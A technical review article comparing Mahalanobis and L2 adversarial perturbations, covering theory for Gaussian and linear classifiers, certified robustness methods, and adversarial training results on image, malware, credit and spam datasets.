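For images, a small Euclidean change can have a large Mahalanobis length. Pfrommer and colleagues found that 2,452 of the 3,072 principal directions of CIFAR-10 together account for 1% of the variance. If each pixel value has a standard deviation of about 0.25, the images have a standard deviation of only 0.028 along an average direction in this group. An L2 change of 0.5 in that direction has a Mahalanobis length of 18. A Mahalanobis ball with radius ε = 7.8, a tenth of the typical Mahalanobis distance between two images,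 extends 0.22 in L2 length along the same direction. Even a random change of L2 length 0.5 typically has a Mahalanobis length of about 16 or more, because most directions have little variance.

Such a change matters only if the classifier responds to it. For a linear classifier with weights w, the two exact radii are related by

L2 radius = Mahalanobis radius × √(wᵀΣw) / ‖w‖₂.

The last factor is the standard deviation of the data along w, so a classifier that relies on a direction in which the data hardly vary can have a large Mahalanobis radius but a tiny L2 radius.

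### Two Gaussian classes

Ordinary training can produce this kind of classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) analyse a model with two equally likely classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Inputs of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, so Σ describes the variation within a class. Maximum-likelihood training recovers μ and Σ, and the classifier predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Its weight along each principal direction of Σ is the component of μ in that direction divided by the variance, so a small but consistent difference between the classes gets a large weight if the data vary little in that direction.

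Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and the class means are (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2). The trained classifier has weights (1, 20) and is right 98.7% of the time, but an L2 change of 0.25 moves a class mean to the boundary. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 84.1% of the time, and it takes an L2 change of 1 to move a class mean to its boundary.

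Ilyas and colleagues then train the same model on the worst L2 changes of length ε. Their Theorem 2 states that training still recovers the true mean, but replaces the covariance with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/κ)I + √(Σ/κ + ¼Σ²),

where κ falls as ε grows. With a very small ε, Σ_r is close to Σ. As ε grows, the identity matrix, which belongs to the attacker's L2 metric, has more influence. The theorem covers small ε and a slightly relaxed problem in which the attacker has to respect the budget only on average.

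In the example, 1/κ is about 0.08 when ε = 0.25. The learned variances are then 1.15 and 0.11 instead of 1 and 0.01, which reduces the relative weight of the narrow feature from 20 to 2. The table shows the accuracy of all three classifiers on unperturbed inputs and under the worst perturbations of each kind.

| Classifier | No changes | L2 changes up to 0.25 | Mahalanobis changes up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
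| Standard training | 98.7% | 50% | 89% |
| Training on L2 changes | 91.6% | 79.5% | 65% |
| Wide feature only | 84.1% | 77.3% | 50% |

The standard classifier is the worst of the three under L2 changes but the best under Mahalanobis changes measured with Σ. In this model, a linear classifier has accuracy Φ(r), where r is the Mahalanobis distance from a class mean to the boundary, and its accuracy under Mahalanobis changes of size ε is Φ(r − ε). The most accurate classifier is therefore also the most robust at every Mahalanobis radius, and training against L2 changes reduces that robustness.

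Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues expresses vulnerability as a mismatch between the two metrics. The attacker tries to increase the squared Mahalanobis distance between an input and the mean of its class, but pays a penalty of C times the squared L2 length of the change. (The printed theorem omits the square, but the proof uses it.) If C exceeds 1/λmin, the expected squared distance rises by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

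where d is the number of features. For a fixed total variance, this is smallest when Σ is a multiple of the identity. In the example with C = 200, the rise is 3.01, nearly all of it from the narrow feature. If both features had the same variance and the total stayed the same, it would be 0.04.

The theorem concerns likelihood rather than classification errors, because the attacker moves an input away from the mean of its own class without regard to the other class. The accuracies in the table measure the damage more directly.

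By Theorem 3, training on L2 perturbations brings the direction of the weights closer to the line joining the class means for the least favourable μ. In the example, the angle between the weights and this line falls from 76 to 52 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as a reason why the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

An experiment with real networks also gives evidence that adversarial changes use patterns that help with classification. Researchers slightly altered CIFAR-10 images so that a standard network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then gave the images those wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The small changes must therefore have carried useful information about the classes, but the experiment did not measure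 whether this information was in low-variance directions.

### Leaving the region of the data

The same geometry appears in models that estimate how probable an input is. In *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) fit a single Gaussian to the data and look for the L2 change of size ε that lowers an input's likelihood the most. If the input is at the mean, the worst change points along the covariance eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, λmin, and the log-likelihood falls by ε²/(2λmin). In the example with the wide and narrow features, a step of 0.25 from a class mean lowers that class's density by a factor of 23 along the narrow feature, but by only 3% along the wide one.

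For an input away from the mean, the worst perturbation stretches the input's deviation along every principal direction, and most where the variance is smallest. If all variances are equal, the perturbation moves the input directly away from the mean.

Deep generative models can be very sensitive too. Pope and colleagues attacked GLOW, a network that computes image likelihoods, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The negative log-likelihood of one frog picture rose from 1.6 to 150. Lowering an image's likelihood in this way need not change a classifier's output, since the classifier may ignore the direction of the perturbation.

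Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain why a classifier might fail in such directions. They assume that the inputs of each class lie on a k-dimensional surface in a d-dimensional space. The training data lie only on these surfaces, but L2 robustness requires the classifier to be correct everywhere within ε of them, a region that has all d dimensions. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off a surface, so a higher codimension gives perturbations more ways to move an input away from the data.

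If the data lie on a flat surface, a Mahalanobis ball has no width in the directions off that surface, so a certificate for the ball covers none of the off-surface changes that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study. Their argument shows only that the data do not prevent a network from misclassifying inputs changed in this way, not that the network does misclassify them.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that no single boundary is best for every norm. Suppose two classes lie on concentric spheres with radii 1 and 3 in about 100 dimensions. The best boundary for L2 is a sphere halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from both. The best boundary for L-infinity comes within an L2 distance of 0.26 of the inner sphere, and in general this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. They cite a digit classifier trained against L-infinity changes whose accuracy fell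 to 35% under L2 attacks. In their view, the classifier had learned the boundary that its training favored rather than overfitting. The theorem covers Lp norms, but the Gaussian example shows the same conflict between L2 and Mahalanobis distance.

### Where adversarial changes lie in trained networks

Several studies have looked for attacks in low-variance directions. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes how to plant vulnerabilities in these directions, using signals made by projecting CIFAR-100 images onto the last principal components of the training data. It concludes that low-variance components are enough for adversarial vulnerabilities to exist. This result shows that networks can respond to such signals, but not that ordinary training makes them do so.

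Pfrommer and colleagues tested networks without planted signals on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found that attacks succeed even within subspaces that contribute nothing to classification accuracy. The Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues does not explain this result, because its classifier gives no weight to directions in which the classes do not differ. The result fits the codimension argument better. Image data has many such directions. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) reports that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images lose little when projected onto only 200 principal components.

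*Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) whitened clean and adversarial images and found that the adversarial ones had greater variance in the later, low-variance principal components. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because whitening magnifies any change in a low-variance direction, so random noise would have a similar effect.

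The most detailed measurements, from the thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), partly contradict a simple account based on the smallest eigenvector. The thesis covers twelve networks trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. For 10,000 images per network, it finds nearby points on the decision boundary using a version of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it. It then measures how much of the change from each image to its boundary point lies along each principal component.

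| Principal components | Share of data variance | Share of adversarial change |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | below about 1% |
| Middle | 29% | most of the rest, and the most per component |
| Lowest | 1% | 40% to 80% |

The lowest components account for a large share of the attacks' size mainly because there are so many of them. On CIFAR-10 they make up about 80% of all components, so a random change would also put about 80% of its size there. None of the attacks was more concentrated in the lowest components than chance would predict, and most were less so. The attacks were more concentrated than chance in the middle components.

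The shares are also based on absolute coefficients rather than squared ones, which exaggerates the contribution of many small coefficients. Suppose the coefficient of each of 600 middle components is twice as large as that of each of the 2,452 lowest components. The lowest components then account for 67% of the absolute total but only 51% of the squared L2 length.

The preference for middle components makes sense if networks behave somewhat like the Gaussian classifier, whose weights depend on both the variance and the difference between the classes. The lowest components may carry too little class information to get much weight. The measured changes are still very long in Mahalanobis distance. In the same illustration, the lowest components account for about 99% of the squared Mahalanobis length if the variances within each group are equal.

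Ordinary boundary points are visually identical to the original images, but when the thesis restricts the search to high-variance components, the boundary points have blacked-out areas, different colours or faint traces of another class. The distance to these points is also a much better predictor than the ordinary L2 distance of how well networks classify new images. It averages 28.1 on a score based on conditional mutual information, compared with 5.7 for the L2 distance.

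A search along high-variance features can still miss an obvious weakness. In the thesis's example, the class label depends only on whether one feature is near 1 or −1, while the other features have a standard deviation of 10. The decision boundary is at an L2 distance of 1, but searching along the high-variance features hardly approaches it.

### Linear classifiers under Mahalanobis attacks

The Gaussian example assumes that the classifier knows the true distribution. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that learn from a limited sample. Inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and a true linear score determines the label, possibly with noise. The number of features d and the number of training examples n both go to infinity, with the ratio α = n/d fixed.

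The attacker can add any perturbation δ with δᵀV⁻¹δ ≤ ε², where V is the attack matrix. V = I gives an L2 attack, and V = Σ, the data covariance, gives a Mahalanobis attack. Training uses the same kind of constraint, with its own matrix D and budget ε_t. By the dual-norm formula, the worst perturbation during training lowers the margin of a classifier with weights θ by ε_t√(θᵀDθ), up to a scaling factor. Training is therefore an ordinary minimization problem with this amount subtracted from every margin.

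The adversarial error is the sum of two parts. The ordinary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but an attacker can flip. Tanner and colleagues derive exact limits for both. The boundary error depends on the attack through

ε√(θᵀVθ / θᵀΣθ),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the attacker can move the score.

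The share of predictions an L2 attack can flip depends on ε divided by the standard deviation of the data along θ. For example, if a classifier matches a noiseless true rule exactly, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can flip 8% of its predictions when the standard deviation along θ is 1, and 68% when it is 0.1.

For a Mahalanobis attack with V = Σ, the number is ε for every classifier, so the attacker can reach the boundary from the same share of inputs whatever the weights are. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes on the remaining inputs, so the most accurate linear classifier is also the most robust, as with the two Gaussian classes. Accuracy and robustness therefore conflict in this model only when the attack differs in shape from the data.

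Tanner and colleagues prove a related result for data with only one type of feature, where Σ, V and D are all multiples of the identity. As the amount of data per feature, α, grows, the benefit of adversarial training vanishes at a rate of 1/α. With two types of features and an L2 attack, the choice of D still matters even when data is plentiful. Training that protects the low-variance features more lowers the boundary error but raises the ordinary error, so the total error can rise or fall.

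Equal protection in all directions worked well in their simulations because it affects low-variance features most. They also found that making the entries of D proportional to the inverse eigenvalues of the data covariance was effective on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a clothing-image dataset. This D allows the largest changes where the data vary least, which is the opposite of a Mahalanobis ball.

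The effect of adversarial training also depends on how the attack relates to the true score. If the attack is strongest in directions irrelevant to the label, enough adversarial training removes the boundary error without raising the ordinary error. If the attack is strongest along the true score, more protection reduces accuracy, and an intermediate training budget is best.

Besides adversarial training, a penalty on large weights can improve robustness. This is called regularization, and Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, ask which penalty suits which attack. They extend the theory to penalties of the form wᵀRw and derive an upper bound on the gap between robust error in training and on new data. One term of the bound grows with ε and with the dual norm of the weights. This suggests penalizing that dual norm:

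- **L2 attacks:** the L2 norm of the weights.
- **L-infinity attacks:** the L1 norm.
- **Mahalanobis attacks:** √(wᵀΣw), so R = Σ.

The exact theory and simulations with 1,000 features support choosing the dual penalty, though an upper bound alone does not prove that a penalty is best. Under Mahalanobis attacks, the dual penalty gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with ε. Under L-infinity attacks, the best penalty moved gradually from L2 to L1 as ε increased, and L1 beat L2 when attacks were strong and data scarce.

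Vilucchio and colleagues measure the size of a perturbation with a matrix that plays the role of Σ⁻¹, but their printed error formula uses this matrix where the dual norm requires its inverse, so anyone who applies these formulas has to check the matrices. The results also assume Gaussian data, linear classifiers and matrices that share their principal directions.

The penalty for Mahalanobis attacks, wᵀΣw, can make L2 attacks easier. For the wide and narrow features, the penalty is 100 times as large for a weight on the wide feature as for an equal weight on the narrow one. The classifier therefore tends to rely on the narrow feature, where a small L2 change does the most damage.

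### Mahalanobis scores with L2 certificates

A classifier can use Mahalanobis distances and still come with an L2 certificate. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, propose ELLIPS, which describes each class i by a mean μᵢ, a covariance Σᵢ and a frequency πᵢ. The score of the class is

−(x − μᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ,

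and the highest score wins. This is the standard method of quadratic discriminant analysis.

Let m be the difference between the two highest scores at x. A change of L2 length t can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2ct + at². Here c is half the largest slope of the score difference at x, and a measures how strongly the difference can curve downwards. The prediction is therefore stable up to

r = m / (√(c² + am) + c).

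Here w is the winning class, and c is the largest L2 norm of Σ_w⁻¹(x − μ_w) − Σᵢ⁻¹(x − μᵢ) over all competing classes i. The constant a is the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue of any Σᵢ⁻¹ − Σ_w⁻¹, or zero if no eigenvalue is negative.

If all classes have the same covariance, a is zero and the radius r is m/(2c). At a class mean in the two-feature example, m is 20 and c is 40, so r is 0.25, which is the exact L2 distance to the boundary. The narrow feature makes c large because the difference between the class means along that feature is divided by its variance of 0.01.

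The same effect limits when Emmanouilidis and colleagues can guarantee that a robust classifier exists. They enclose most of each class in an ellipsoid and require that few inputs of other classes come within an L2 distance of 2ε of it. To check this, they enlarge the ellipsoid's Mahalanobis radius by 2ε/√λmin. In the example with ε = 0.25, this adds 5 to the radius, but the class means are only 4.5 apart, so the condition fails.

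Images within a class do not follow a Gaussian distribution, so the full method, GENELLIPS, first converts an image into features with a pretrained encoder. Emmanouilidis and colleagues fine-tune the encoder to make the features more Gaussian and their variance more equal across directions. More equal variances bring Mahalanobis and L2 distance closer together, which reduces the mismatch that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

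To get a radius in pixels, the method divides the feature-space radius by a local Lipschitz constant L of the encoder. The printed formula mistakenly multiplies only the square root in the denominator by L, instead of the whole denominator. With equal covariances and a large L, this error makes the radius almost twice as large as it should be.

Even the corrected formula requires a proven upper bound on L. Emmanouilidis and colleagues instead use CLEVER, which estimates L from gradients at sampled points. An estimate that is too low makes the claimed radius too large. Their certified accuracies on images are therefore estimates, without a proof for each image.

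The theory also assumes that the features are close to a Gaussian mixture. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted distributions is at most η, certified accuracy on real features is at most √(η/2) below its value under the fitted mixture. A divergence of 0.02 allows a drop of up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 allows a drop of up to 100, so the bound no longer guarantees any accuracy. The assumption is needed only to predict certified accuracy from the fitted mixture. The radius at a particular input depends on the scores and the encoder, whatever the distribution of the data.

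The table compares the reported certified accuracies with the best other results that Emmanouilidis and colleagues list.

| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GENELLIPS | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% | 45.7% | 31.1% |
| Best other method without a diffusion model | 81.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 45.0% | 30.4% |
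| DensePure, which uses a diffusion model | – | – | – | 67.0% | 42.2% |

GENELLIPS also classifies 90.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, more than the other methods listed for that dataset. Its clearest lead is on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. At radius 1 on CIFAR-10 and at both radii on ImageNet, it is at most one percentage point ahead of the best method without a diffusion model, so a modest underestimate of L could account for the difference. GENELLIPS takes 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image, compared with 3.0 for ordinary randomized smoothing and 36 for DensePure, but randomized smoothing provides an actual certificate.

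## Does training on Mahalanobis perturbations protect against realistic attacks?

In experiments on malware, loan and spam data, networks trained on Mahalanobis perturbations usually resisted attacks better than networks trained on L2 perturbations. Most of these gains were a few percentage points, much smaller than the gains from either kind of adversarial training over standard training. On Windows malware, a list of the features an attacker can alter worked better than any covariance matrix in most settings.

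### Finding the worst change in an ellipsoid

Adversarial training first searches the perturbation model for the change that most increases the network's loss, a measure of its error on the correct label. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs, and repeats. For a Mahalanobis ball, the search problem is

maximize loss(f(x + δ), y) subject to √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ε.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A short change δ raises the loss by about gᵀδ, so by the dual-norm argument for linear classifiers, the best step of Mahalanobis length α is

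αΣg / √(gᵀΣg).

Multiplying by Σ turns the step towards directions where the data vary a lot. If the accumulated change leaves the ellipsoid, the search scales the change down to Mahalanobis length ε. In whitened coordinates, this is the ordinary L2 attack, and scaling down gives the nearest point in the ball.

Erdemir and colleagues shrink the change in the same way but take the ordinary gradient step, along g instead of Σg. They call the shrinking a projection, which is correct for an L2 ball but not for an ellipsoid in the original coordinates. The Euclidean projection onto an ellipsoid multiplies the component along each principal direction by λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ), where μ ≥ 0 is the same for all directions. It therefore shortens the change most where the data vary least, whereas their shrinking shortens every component by the same factor.

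The difference can be large. If the loss increases only with the first of the two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, so that g = (1, 0), the step along Σg is (ε, 0.8ε), which raises the loss by ε. Rescaling the ordinary gradient gives (0.6ε, 0), which raises it by only 0.6ε. If the largest variance is 10,000 times the smallest, the rescaled gradient can produce as little as 2% of the largest possible increase.

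The method of Erdemir and colleagues perturbs each input by a weighted sum of ordinary gradients, and Σ affects only the weights. Where the gradient is nearly constant, L2 and Mahalanobis training therefore move an input in the same direction and differ only in how far they move it. The experiments test training on these perturbations, not on the worst perturbation in the Mahalanobis ellipsoid.

### Malware, loans and spam

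The networks have four fully connected layers (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021, *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*). During training, the researchers altered 90% of the examples in the class an attacker would want to disguise, such as malware. The distortion below is the average L2 length of the changes, which they matched across methods.

For Windows malware, the researchers tested the networks on 9,000 altered malicious files. Some attacks added bytes until a known detector's score fell far enough. Others added a block of constant bytes or text from a Microsoft licence agreement. Because these attacks affect only three groups of features, the researchers also trained a network on changes to those groups alone, which they call a mask. The table shows the percentage of altered files that each network still detected. A network with standard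 training detected 73%.

| Training | Distortion 0.1 | Distortion 6.7 | Distortion 18 | Distortion 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 88.4 |
| Mahalanobis, all programs | 85.0 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Mahalanobis, harmless programs | 85.4 | 89.0 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| Weighted by correlation with the label | 85.3 | 88.2 | 90.5 | 89.7 |
| Weighted by Shapley values | 85.2 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
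| Mask | 85.3 | 92.0 | 94.8 | 95.8 |

The mask was best at five of the six distortions tested, and its lead over L2 training grew to 7.4 points. But the researchers chose the mask knowing which attacks they would test, which gave it an unusual advantage. The covariance of harmless programs gained at most 2.7 points over L2 training, and only about half a point at the two largest distortions. The feature-importance weights did about as well as the covariance, so there is little reason here to prefer it to a simpler weighting. Adversarial training also made one attack, padding with zeros, more successful. The attack fooled the classifier 35 times in 1,000 after standard training, but more than 50 times in 1,000 after either L2 or Mahalanobis training at distortion 18.

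The altered PDF malware came from EvadeML, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in a document. The classifier with standard training detected 11.1% of these files, the one with L2 training detected 87.4%, and the one with Mahalanobis training, which used the covariance of harmless files, detected 92.9%. Accuracy on unaltered files was 99.5% with standard training, 97.6% with L2 training and 97.8% with Mahalanobis training.

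The German Credit results are much weaker. The test used 155 altered applications from LowProFool, an attack that takes the importance of each feature into account. Mahalanobis training raised the defence rate by at most four applications, from 66.4% to 69.0%. Accuracy on unaltered applications was 69.7% with standard training, although approving everyone would be right for 70% of the dataset. At distortion 1, accuracy fell to about 65% for both L2 and Mahalanobis training. The defence rate is weak evidence of robustness here, because a network could also catch more altered applications by rejecting more applicants overall.

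For Twitter spam, the main attack fits a simple model around each account to find which features make it look suspicious, then changes those features. At distortion 1, the L2-trained classifier detected 87.3% of the altered accounts, and the Mahalanobis-trained classifier that used the covariance of all users detected 93.3%. At distortion 0.7, however, the Mahalanobis-trained classifier that used the covariance of legitimate users detected 89.1%, slightly less than the 89.6% for the L2-trained classifier.

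### The large gains on spam

Erdemir and colleagues also attacked the spam detector with standard methods from image research. The figures below are defence rates after training at distortion 1. The Mahalanobis network used the covariance of legitimate users.

| Attack | L2 training | Mahalanobis training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.5 | 40.20% | 81.34% |
| FGSM, ε = 1 | 32.98% | 79.85% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 52.77% | 61.89% |
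| DeepFool | 53.22% | 88.75% |
| Projected gradient descent in L2, ε = 0.5 | 90.18% | 93.33% |
| Projected gradient descent in L2, ε = 0.7 | 88.38% | 93.14% |

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step that normally changes every feature by ε. With 31 features and ε = 0.5, such a step has an L2 length of 2.8, far more than the average training distortion of 1. This probably explains why a one-step attack did more damage than projected gradient descent with the same ε. The 41-point gain was therefore measured against changes much larger than those in training. Against L2 changes shorter than the training distortion, the gain was 3 to 5 points.

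The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool figures are harder to interpret. Both attacks look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, with no fixed limit on its size. They should therefore fool nearly any network, and the size of the change needed measures the network's robustness. High defence rates suggest that the search often failed or that the altered accounts were made by attacking another network.

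L2 training limits every change to the same maximum length, whereas Mahalanobis changes, even when rescaled to the same average distortion, are longer on inputs where the gradient points in a high-variance direction. Some of the benefit of Mahalanobis training may come from these longer changes. Erdemir and colleagues tested a combined method that also caps the L2 length. At distortion 0.3, defence rates against L2 changes of size 0.5 were 30.5% for L2 training, 47.9% for the combined method and 61.8% for Mahalanobis training. The shape of the set of allowed changes therefore seems to help, but removing the longest changes loses almost half of the gain over L2 training.

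These results also seem to conflict with the theory for linear classifiers, in which Mahalanobis training favours low-variance features and so makes small L2 attacks easier. The training algorithm may explain the difference, because its steps follow ordinary gradients and so still move inputs along low-variance features that the network relies on, much as L2 training does. Steps along Σg would move inputs far less along those features and might leave the network more exposed to L2 attacks. Erdemir and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of step.

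### Attacks prepared in advance

The malware tests mostly used files prepared in advance, whereas an attacker who knows the defence can search for its weaknesses. For Windows, the researchers ran byte-adding attacks against a standard network, an L2-trained network and a decision-tree model, then tested all the defended networks on the resulting files. None of these files came from an attack on a Mahalanobis-trained network. The altered PDFs came with the dataset, so the 92.9% detection rate applies to an existing collection. A new run of EvadeML against the defended network could find altered PDFs that it fails to detect.

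This weakness is common in the field. In their review of attacks on tabular data, Dyrmishi and colleagues found adversarial training or a variant of it in 18 studies, more than any other defence, but few evaluations of attacks against such defences.

### Integers, categories and formulas

Many valid changes to tabular data are not small movements in a continuous space. Erdemir and colleagues treated the 14 integer features of the spam data as continuous. For German Credit, they dropped the categorical features that have no natural order, leaving 12 of the 20 features. The reported robustness therefore does not cover an applicant who lies about one of the dropped features.

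One-hot encoding, the usual way to represent a category, uses one column per category, with a 1 in the correct column and 0 in the others. Xu and colleagues include these columns in the covariance matrix, which can reflect that 18-year-old parents are rare. The columns always add up to 1. An ellipsoid with zero width in one direction can enforce this, but it still contains invalid mixtures, such as 0.7 of one category and 0.3 of another.

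A Mahalanobis ball can also exclude every valid change of category. If two categories have frequencies p and q, switching between them has a Mahalanobis length of at least

√(1/p + 1/q),

whatever happens to the other features. This is never less than 2. With ε = 1, a network can therefore be trained or certified against fractional mixtures without being tested on a single real switch. The attack of Xu and colleagues avoids mixtures by adjusting the probability of each category and then drawing one, so that the classifier always receives a valid row.

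Exact formulas linking features cause the opposite problem, because the ball contains changes that no attacker can make, as it does with immutable features. In Lending Club data, for example, the loan size, interest rate and term determine the monthly instalment. The relation is not linear, so a covariance matrix can only approximate it, and almost every point in a full-dimensional ellipsoid violates it. Including these impossible points doesn't make a certificate unsafe, but it makes one harder to obtain and can waste training on attacks that will never occur.

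Training on unrealistic perturbations protects against realistic attacks much better in some applications than in others. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, and tested them with realistic ones. For botnet traffic, training on ordinary L2 attacks gave 100% accuracy against a realistic attack on all three datasets, although none of the training examples satisfied the realism constraints. For Windows malware, training on unrealistic examples raised accuracy under a realistic attack only from 76.25% to 76.83%. Training on the same number of realistic examples raised it to 95.24%, while using four times as many unrealistic examples did not help.

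Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction and size of the changes. The average cosine similarity between realistic and unrealistic changes, which is 1 if they point the same way, was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets but only 0.39 for malware. The realistic malware changes were also far larger. An ellipsoid can help only if its long axes match the attacker's directions, and the variation between ordinary files may not match them. The malware detector was a random forest retrained on examples from a separate neural network, so its failure does not directly contradict the gains of Erdemir and colleagues.

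*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that training on infeasible feature changes can make a malware detector more vulnerable. It recommends training on all the transformations an attacker can carry out, and only those.

### Tabular attacks and defences in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies support some premises of the early work, but the ones below did not train networks on Mahalanobis perturbations. *TabAttackBench* ran five attacks on eleven datasets and compared the Mahalanobis length of each perturbation with an outlier cutoff. On the Adult census data, L-infinity attacks exceeded the cutoff almost every time, while the Carlini–Wagner attack did so 14% to 34% of the time. This supports the claim that common attacks can break the pattern of the data. However, the L-infinity attacks could move each feature by up to 0.3 of its range, while Carlini–Wagner sought the smallest change, so these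 rates reflect the size of the perturbations as well as their shape.

Attacks can also succeed without leaving the data distribution. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* describes a neural network that compresses numerical and categorical features into a short list of continuous numbers. The attack alters this list and converts it back into a valid row. On a dataset of phishing websites, the attack fooled a simple neural network 98% of the time, and about 81% of attempts both succeeded and passed a Mahalanobis outlier test on the compressed data. The paper's formula for the test's cutoff omits a square root, which would make the cutoff 26.3 instead of 5.1 for this dataset. If the software has the same error, the test missed many outliers.

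Other researchers enforce constraints directly. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) shows that an attack designed for images put values as high as 247,739 into one-hot columns of network traffic data. Adding constraints prevented this and took little extra computing time. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports that attacks on a credit-scoring network were just as effective when they followed the relations between features much more closely.

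Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) test constraints most directly in *FraudBench*. They attacked a network trained on Lending Club data, using perturbations within an L-infinity radius of 0.1 in standardized features. When they ran an unconstrained attack and then discarded invalid rows, an average of only 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step, 2,071 attacks succeeded and satisfied all the constraints. The number rose to 2,832 when they also restricted the attack to features the borrower controls. On a dataset of online payments, the same kind of restriction reduced successful attacks from 94 to 4, because the network relied mostly on features the attacker could not alter.

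Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training on L-infinity attacks helped on all three datasets with meaningful constraints. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks the rare bad cases above the rest. Under constrained attack, the training raised this area from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club data, from 0.412 to 0.453 on online payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 on simulated card payments. On Lending Club, the trained network's 0.316 under attack is slightly higher than the undefended network's 0.308 without attack, so the ten-step attack may have been too weak to expose the trained network's remaining errors.
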